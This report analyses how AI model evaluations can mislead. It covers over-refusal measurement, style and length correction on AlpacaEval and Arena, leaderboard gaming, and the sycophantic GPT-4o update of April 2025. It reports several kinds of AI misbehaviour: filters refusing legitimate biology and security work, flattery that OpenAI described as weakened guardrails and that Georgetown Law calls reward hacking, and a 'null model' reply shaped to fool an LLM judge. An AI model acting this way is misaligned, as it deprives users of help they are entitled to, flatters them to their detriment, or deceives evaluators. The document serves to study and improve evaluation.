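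OpenAI's newer method grades the answer instead of the request. Training penalizes answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for clear or severe violations, and rewards the remaining answers according to how helpful they are. A model can therefore explain the general principles of igniting fireworks safely and leave out details that would help a bomb-maker. If it can't safely say anything useful, it can still earn some reward by refusing, explaining why and suggesting an alternative. According to OpenAI, the method improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training on refusals.

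Safe completions make needless refusal harder to measure. XSTest could largely rely on spotting refusals, but a model can now give a long, polite response that leaves out everything the user needed, which a count of refusals would miss. The remedy is to grade whether answers to harmless questions are useful, applying StrongREJECT's idea in reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly does this by also checking for excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats.

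### A better trade-off or a different point on the same one

An update can make a model safer by improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it more likely to refuse both. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones. If an update changes these rates to 2% and 3%, the model has improved on both measures. If the update changes them to 2% and 9%, it has probably just made the model more likely to refuse both kinds of request. The model answers 2% of harmful requests in either case, so readers can tell the two updates apart only if the developer publishes both rates.

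The 2026 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, contain examples of both. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used safe completion rate as the primary metric, measured needless refusal alongside it, and reported a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5 looks more like a move along the trade-off, at least for cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool. In Anthropic's tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

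OpenAI's result is probably real, but its test favours new models. The harmful prompts come from difficult conversations that existing models were not yet handling ideally. A new model tested on its predecessor's worst cases will tend to show progress, for the same reason that students who did unusually badly on one exam tend to do better on the next. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and it makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, which attackers had designed to defeat earlier models. A fairer comparison would use prompts selected without any of the models in mind.

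Some prominent safety results still measure only one of the two errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. The biosecurity organization SecureBio found a similar jump when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused one kind of harmful biology request. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every time. Outside testing caught this fault, but a 100% refusal rate on harmful requests can't show whether the fix also affected legitimate biologists.

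*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar case from OpenAI's own card. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after noticing that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. An adjustment like this can quickly restore the harm figure, but any increase in refusals of harmless requests would appear in the over-refusal rate.

These results can't show whether publishing both rates causes models to improve, because no developer has trained one model under paired reporting and an otherwise identical one without it. The change to safe completions is a more direct explanation for OpenAI's gains, because it altered what the training rewards. Paired reporting may still have encouraged that change, since a developer who tracked only harmful compliance would have had little reason to make it.

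### Who sets the penalty

If one model gives fewer harmful answers than another but refuses more harmless requests, someone has to decide how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

The answer depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. The update cut the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 2% and raised the rate of needless refusals from 4% to 9%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, that means three fewer harmful answers for every five extra needless refusals, which seems a reasonable trade-off. But if one request in a thousand is harmful in real use, the update prevents 30 harmful answers per million requests and adds 49,950 needless refusals, or 1,665 for each harmful answer prevented. That could be justified when the harmful requests are about biological weapons, but absurd when they are about swearing.

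Developers have wide discretion in making this choice, as an example from Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, released in June, came with filters that pass some questions about sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the filters cautious so that it could release the model quickly. They sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

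An average like that can hide a heavy burden on a few groups of users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and it had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. An 85% reduction could mean that the filters became more precise, which would be a real improvement, or that Anthropic only lowered their sensitivity, which would be a new choice about how heavily to penalize each kind of error.

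For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic openly chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless uses. The filters still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an apology from Anthropic for using some safeguards that users couldn't see. Anthropic had preferred them because it could target them narrowly and so cause very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier for attackers to probe, and the company expected them to block more harmless requests until it improved them. A comparison based only on the two error rates would therefore have favoured the invisible safeguards.

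Developers can also penalize the two errors differently for different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Both arrangements can reduce the two errors together because they use information about the user that no single prompt contains. They also make a single published pair of error rates less informative, because the rates differ between groups of users.

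Outside testers also penalize refusals. When Fable 5 passed a question to Opus 4.8, Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answer and reported a blended score. Vals AI published one score that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. The blended score is more useful to someone deciding what to buy, while the score that counts refusals as failures is closer to the experience of a user who needs Fable itself. Neither gives credit for a correct refusal, so capability rankings can push developers towards fewer refusals, just as accuracy rankings push them towards more guessing.

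### Do these scores just measure capability?

Richard Ren and colleagues raised a broader objection in the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. To test this, they ran dozens of models on standard capability tests, combined each model's results into one capability score, and calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

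Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. Two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score, which also rewards a model for being right, improved almost in step with capability. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated weakly with it. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety tests report such correlations and favour measures that don't simply improve with scale.

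AA-Omniscience has the same division between its two measures. On the first version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies wrong answers on about 24% of the questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% at launch and a net score close to zero. Fable 5.1 was therefore somewhat more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, and its much higher net score came entirely from greater accuracy, not from a greater tendency to admit ignorance.

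Wrong answers fell from about 39% of questions with Grok 4 to 24% with Fable 5.1, and people who act on the answers benefit whatever caused the drop. The safetywashing argument is about who deserves credit and where research money should go, because if scaling alone will fix a problem, safety researchers might do more good elsewhere. It doesn't show that the problem is unimportant or that the benchmark is wrong.

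The correlations are also weaker evidence of causation than they appear. The companies with the largest models tend to spend the most on safety training, so safety would rise with model size even if size itself had no effect on it. Size also seems to affect a model's willingness to admit ignorance less than it affects the model's knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can easily say so, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be.

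Needless refusal is harder to dismiss as a side effect of capability, because a developer can change it by adjusting a filter's sensitivity without changing the model's capability. The over-refusal rate could therefore help detect safetywashing, provided that testers compare models at the same rate of harmful compliance. If a stronger model refuses fewer harmless requests at that rate, it has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Greater capability may well be the reason, but the developer can't have produced the gain by choosing a different penalty.

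## AlpacaEval and Arena: correcting preference scores for length and style

A request for a wedding toast has no single right answer, so a tester can't count errors as they can on SimpleQA's factual questions. AlpacaEval and Arena instead show a judge two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The primary metric depends on how often a model wins. Longer answers tended to win on both tests, and heavy formatting helped too, so a developer could raise a model's ranking on either one by making it wordier. Both projects responded by estimating how much of a score came from style and subtracting it.

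AlpacaEval gives 805 fixed instructions to the model being tested and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Members of the public judge the models in Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in a paper of the same name. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

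### Adding style to a Bradley-Terry model

Arena converts votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β. The log-odds that model A beats model B (the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing) equal the difference in strength, β_A − β_B. A model therefore gains little by beating weak opponents.

In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to this equation in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*:

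log(p / (1 − p)) = (β_A − β_B) + γz

Here p is the probability that A wins, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is a coefficient for how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

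Suppose A is stronger than B by 0.2 in log-odds, γ is 0.9, and A's answer is twice as long, which makes z 0.33. Style then adds 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.3, so the log-odds are 0.5 and A's win rate is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. Setting z to zero leaves log-odds of 0.2 and a win rate of 55%. On Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, removing style cuts A's lead from 87 points to 35.

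The regression can separate strength from style because answer lengths vary from one vote to the next. In this example, A should win 62% of votes when its answer is twice as long as B's, 55% when the lengths are equal, and 48% when its answer is half as long. If A won 62% of the time regardless of length, γ would be close to zero and the difference in strength would account for the whole lead.

Li and colleagues controlled for response length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

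AlpacaEval had adopted a similar correction a few months earlier, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). A regression predicts the judge's preference from the model's strength, the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, so going from a long answer to a very long one adds little. Setting this term to zero and averaging the predicted win rate over all 805 instructions gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

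### What the correction did for AlpacaEval

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These results are from early 2024:

| | Raw score, concise | Raw score, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
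| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points. The correction reduced this gap to about 10 points and almost eliminated Mixtral's. The other two models' gaps fell only from about 14 or 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because asking for more detail changes what an answer contains as well as its length.

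The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Several open models that developers had tuned to win preference comparisons fell eight places, which suggests that some of their success came from the length of their answers.

Dubois and colleagues compared the new scores with Arena's ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). This comparison was the closest thing AlpacaEval had to an outcome audit, but Arena did not yet correct for style, and its voters also favoured long answers. The closer match probably means that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments had been more biased towards length than the voters' were, and it doesn't show that the corrected scores measured usefulness.

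### A constant reply that beat real models

A length correction can reward bad answers for being short. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered model did well only when its answers matched the baseline's in length, so the regression predicted a high win rate at equal length. The correction raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term could explain lowered the corrected score to 12.2%.

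In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that ignores the request and always returns the same text. Replies that contained only self-praise or an instruction to pick them won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions did far better, because it caused the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to misidentify the texts it was comparing. After automated tuning, this reply reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The tuning used other public requests, so keeping AlpacaEval's requests secret would not have prevented the attack.

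The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, so the correction added almost ten points. Its constant reply was short, and the regression counts a win by a shorter answer as evidence of extra strength. The regression uses the answers' lengths and the judge's verdicts but has no information about whether an answer addresses the request. It therefore counts any influence on the judge that length doesn't explain, including a trick, as the model's strength.

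Anyone who read a few of these answers would have noticed the problem. But Zheng and colleagues warn that someone trying to cheat could use a language model to write less obvious answers, which a quick look might miss.

### Private tests on Arena

Arena's human voters would not be fooled by a constant reply, but its rules let developers game the scores in another way. They could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores privately, and publish only the version that did best. That version's score will tend to be too high because choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck, as it does when a company ships the best of fifty support models.

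Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million votes on 243 models. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in one month before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. They found ten from Google. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

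They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, as the company was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. Each interval extended about 20 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical submissions would be expected to score about 20 points too high.

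The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing helps in general. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. An earlier version had put the gain at about 100 points, which LMArena disputed. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A 50-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent corresponds to winning 57% of votes, and an 11-point lead to 51.6%.

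LMArena's 11-point estimate comes from simulating identical submissions, so it reflects only luck. The variants in the other simulation also differ in quality, so part of the 50 points reflects a model that voters really prefer. LMArena considers helping developers find that model a benefit of private testing. It also argued that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

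Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. Developers can collect the requests that Arena users send to their models. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than 30%. This could matter because about 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

To estimate the advantage, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that a language model grades Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that human votes would shift as much. The objection is fair,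 and the null model had also scored well on Arena-Hard. Still, the experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can improve on Arena-style requests without becoming more knowledgeable.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417. The announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. LMArena released more than 2,000 of its votes, and The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

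In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to optimize for human preference. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. In *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, heise online noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

The existing style control would have removed some of the advantage, but it did not yet account for emoji or sentiment. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added both in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The larger problem was that the score belonged to a different model from the one Meta released. No style correction could have fixed that; it required a rule about which models may appear in the ranking.

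### Arena's rules since 2025

Arena now requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This requirement appears in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, and in a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The April version let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for tests of public models, but the later version does not mention this option.

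Arena has been more selective about the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Recommendation | Arena's 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private scores go only to the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated cap |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No rule on this |
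| Choose models for votes by how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena lets developers test models anonymously before release, a practice that can produce lucky scores, but it labels those models' scores "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. An earlier LMArena policy applied a similar label only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The current policy covers more models but has no stated threshold.

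New votes gradually reduce the bias that comes from luck. If Arena pools them with the old ones, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point bias to about 7 points. New votes don't remove the advantage of a variant that a developer chose because voters like its style, since new voters will probably like that style too.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other corrections from 2025. In July the company strengthened its limits on repeated requests, which filter out about 10% of votes, and improved how it reduces the weight of votes involving models that appear often. In September it started removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These changes make the scores cleaner, but outsiders still can't tell how much a developer gained from private tests, because Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data but not the scores of unreleased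 variants.

Arena also has a financial interest in keeping developers happy because, according to its *FAQ*, it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). A company that earns money by testing models for developers has little reason to cap their private tests, though none of this shows that customers can buy a better rank.

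Alongside the funding, Arena released an Alignment Index meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. It could serve as a counter-metric to the preference votes if it identifies models that win votes for the wrong reasons.

### Bias or part of quality?

The argument for correcting for style is that voters see it immediately, while checking whether an answer is correct takes work. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer containing a made-up line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human judgments, so it has an interest in making public votes look bad, but the example shows how a confidently stated error can win. Language-model judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Developers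 also train models on preferences like these, which can teach a model to please people rather than help them, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

However, good formatting makes an answer easier to use, and an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their regression can't account for explanations that both improve and lengthen an answer. They also concede that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers. In August 2025, LMArena switched its ranking of search tools back to uncorrected scores after noticing that style had different effects there.

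The regression can't show whether long answers fool voters or help them, because γ is positive either way. In the earlier example, style added 0.3 to the log-odds. If half of that came from useful extra content, the fair win rate would be 59%, between the raw 62% and the corrected 55%. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials, which could show voters the same content with and without formatting. Length is harder to isolate, because extra words usually add some content. An outcome audit could help by checking whether the code ran or the facts were right.

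The corrected score seems the better default for most comparisons between models, because a company can change the length of a model's answers with one sentence in the prompt but can't add knowledge or skill that way. Arena now uses the corrected score for its main text ranking, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in that view for October 28, 2026. The raw score still suits someone who will use a model as is and wants to know which answers people prefer to read. A large gap between the two scores suggests that much of a model's rank comes from presentation.

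## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: guardrails in live product tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although real users had liked the new version in tests before its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with sayings that celebrated hunger.

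### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

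Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs ratings. If the thumbs signal has weight w, flattery changes the total reward by 0.5w − 0.3. Training therefore favours the flattering answer once w exceeds 0.6, despite its lower primary score. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look better without improving, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

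Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, on areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Such tests track thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. But thumbs ratings were now also a training target, so they were unlikely to reveal that OpenAI had optimised for them too heavily.

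OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but their work did not explicitly include checking for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

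The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### The missing measure

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* notes that Anthropic had studied sycophancy in 2022 and 2023, so methods for measuring it existed outside OpenAI. OpenAI's account does not say whether anyone there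 had proposed a sycophancy test for releases.

Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* argues that OpenAI should have had sycophancy tests, but also asks what they would have shown. Even a bad result might not have stopped the release. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. If OpenAI had treated sycophancy like hallucination and deception, it could have weighed a bad score against users' enthusiasm and released the model anyway, as it did with the testers' doubts.

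OpenAI promised changes in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the second, which dealt with release decisions, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only a proxy or a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, publish known limitations with each update, and introduce an "alpha" phase for volunteers.

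These commitments give testers' doubts more weight, but they include no numerical threshold for how sycophantic a model can be before OpenAI blocks its release, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI follows the rule.

### Why user ratings couldn't fill the gap

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people liked sycophantic answers, so user ratings could not serve as even a rough substitute for a sycophancy test. The paper first showed that sycophancy was common. Across 11 models, the AI affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes where the forum's members had voted that the user was in the wrong.

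Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read a hypothetical dispute and an AI response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. In both, random assignment decided whether participants got sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. The table shows how average ratings differed for people who got the sycophantic ones:

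| | Hypothetical dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the hypothetical user) were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two models on user ratings or intent to return would have picked the sycophantic one.

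This is good evidence that people can approve of responses that don't benefit them, but it covers only the short term. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, not whether they later apologized or lost a friend. In the live experiment, the conflicts were real and often ambiguous, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. An outcome audit could contact both groups a few weeks later to ask what they did and how it turned out. OpenAI would need similar follow-up data to reward long-term satisfaction, although a user can remain satisfied with bad advice.

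### Testing a guardrail in an A/B test

A company that can reliably label replies as sycophantic could use the share of such replies as a guardrail in its A/B tests. It would still need a rule for deciding whether an update passes, because any measured difference between two groups of users is partly due to chance.

Suppose 5% of the old version's replies are sycophantic, and the company decides in advance to tolerate an increase of less than one percentage point, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. The company checks one reply per user in each group and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the increase. The new version passes a non-inferiority test, which is also used in clinical trials, if the whole interval lies below one point. A weaker rule requires only that the company find no significant harm, so the new version fails only if the whole interval lies above zero.

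| Replies per group | Measured increase (points) | 90% interval (points) | No significant harm found | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 | pass | fail |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | fail | fail |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | fail | pass |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | pass | pass |

With 1,000 replies per group, a version that might be almost three points worse passes the weaker rule because the test is too small to detect the harm. If the true increase is one point, a version passes about three times in four at this sample size, and almost nine times in ten with 200 replies per group.

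The weaker rule therefore rewards a team for running a small test, while the non-inferiority rule makes passing less likely with a small test because the interval is wide. In this example, the team needs about 5,900 replies per group to give a version that is no more sycophantic than the old one an 80% chance of passing.

In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at the streaming company Spotify, describes how the company uses both rules. New teams often start with the weaker one because it takes less planning and statistical knowledge, but almost all of them switch to non-inferiority tests within a year. Schultzberg thinks the main benefit comes from choosing the margin, because the team has to say how much of one metric it would give up for a gain in another. Guardrail metrics trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments.

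A non-inferiority test compares a new version only with the current one, so if the current version is already sycophantic, an equally sycophantic successor passes. Small losses can also accumulate. Five consecutive updates that each add 0.9 percentage points would raise a 5% sycophancy rate to 9.5%, and each could pass a sufficiently large test with a one-point margin. An absolute limit prevents this accumulation, as does comparing every update with the same old version.

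### A release rule for several metrics

Most products need more than one guardrail. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg and two Spotify colleagues propose releasing a change only if at least one success metric significantly improves and every guardrail is significantly non-inferior. A success metric is one the change is meant to improve, like the primary metric in this report.

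Statisticians usually make each test stricter when they run several, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. This makes sense for the success metrics, since a lucky result on any one could get a useless change released. If the company accepts a 5% risk of releasing a useless change this way and has two success metrics, it should test each at 2.5%.

The guardrails don't need this correction, because a change must pass all of them. Suppose a change makes sycophancy worse by the full margin. The company can release it only if the sycophancy test wrongly passes it. The chance of that is at most 5%, and adding other guardrails can't raise the chance of release.

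However, each added guardrail is another chance to reject a good change. Suppose a change must pass one success test and five guardrail tests, each with 80% power. A change with the hoped-for benefit and no harm then has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the six results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the company would reject about three-quarters of its good changes. With ten guardrails, the chance of passing the guardrails alone is about 11%.

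The solution is to give each test more power. If β is the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change and G is the number of guardrails, each test gets a miss rate of β/(G + 1). With a β of 0.2 and five guardrails, this is 0.2/6, or 3.3%, so each test needs 96.7% power. The chance that a good change fails at least one of the six tests can't exceed the sum of their miss rates, which is 20%, so it passes all six at least 80% of the time, even if the metrics are correlated. If they are independent, it passes about 82% of the time.

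More power requires more data, about 11,500 replies per group rather than 5,900 in the sycophancy example. If the company instead kept the smaller sample and mistakenly divided the guardrails' false-positive rate by six, each guardrail's chance of passing a harmless change would fall from 80% to about 54%. The need for extra data is a practical reason to limit the number of guardrails, especially for rare harms that already require large samples.

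Spotify's full rule has two more conditions. No metric may show a statistically significant deterioration, and the experiment must pass quality checks, such as whether the two groups have the expected sizes. A version that increased sycophancy by 0.5 points in the large test would fail the first condition, even though the increase is within the margin. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the rule keeps the risks of both kinds of wrong decision within chosen limits, assuming the company has chosen the right metrics.

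That assumption failed at OpenAI in April 2025. Ratings, preferences and usage could all improve as the model became more sycophantic, so the update would probably have passed a non-inferiority test on any of them. A sycophancy guardrail would have required OpenAI to show that any increase in sycophancy was small before it could release the update on the basis of positive user feedback.

### Sycophancy figures since the rollback

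OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in live tests by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with its predecessor, GPT-4o, among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card also reports offline sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking.

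The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline result may partly show that the model learned to satisfy the grader. The live figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations, although they could contain the same errors if OpenAI used the same grader. OpenAI published only the percentage reductions, so readers can't tell how many sycophantic replies remained or whether the model had to meet any limit.

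Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude would have met a 10% limit on the overall rate despite the high rates on these two topics, so a guardrail for sycophancy should probably have separate limits for sensitive topics.

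Anthropic also reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. The term seems to mean the opposite of flattery, so the frequency of such responses would be a natural counter-metric.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards for ChatGPT's everyday models put more emphasis on related harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, both report tests in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but neither has a separate safety section on sycophancy.

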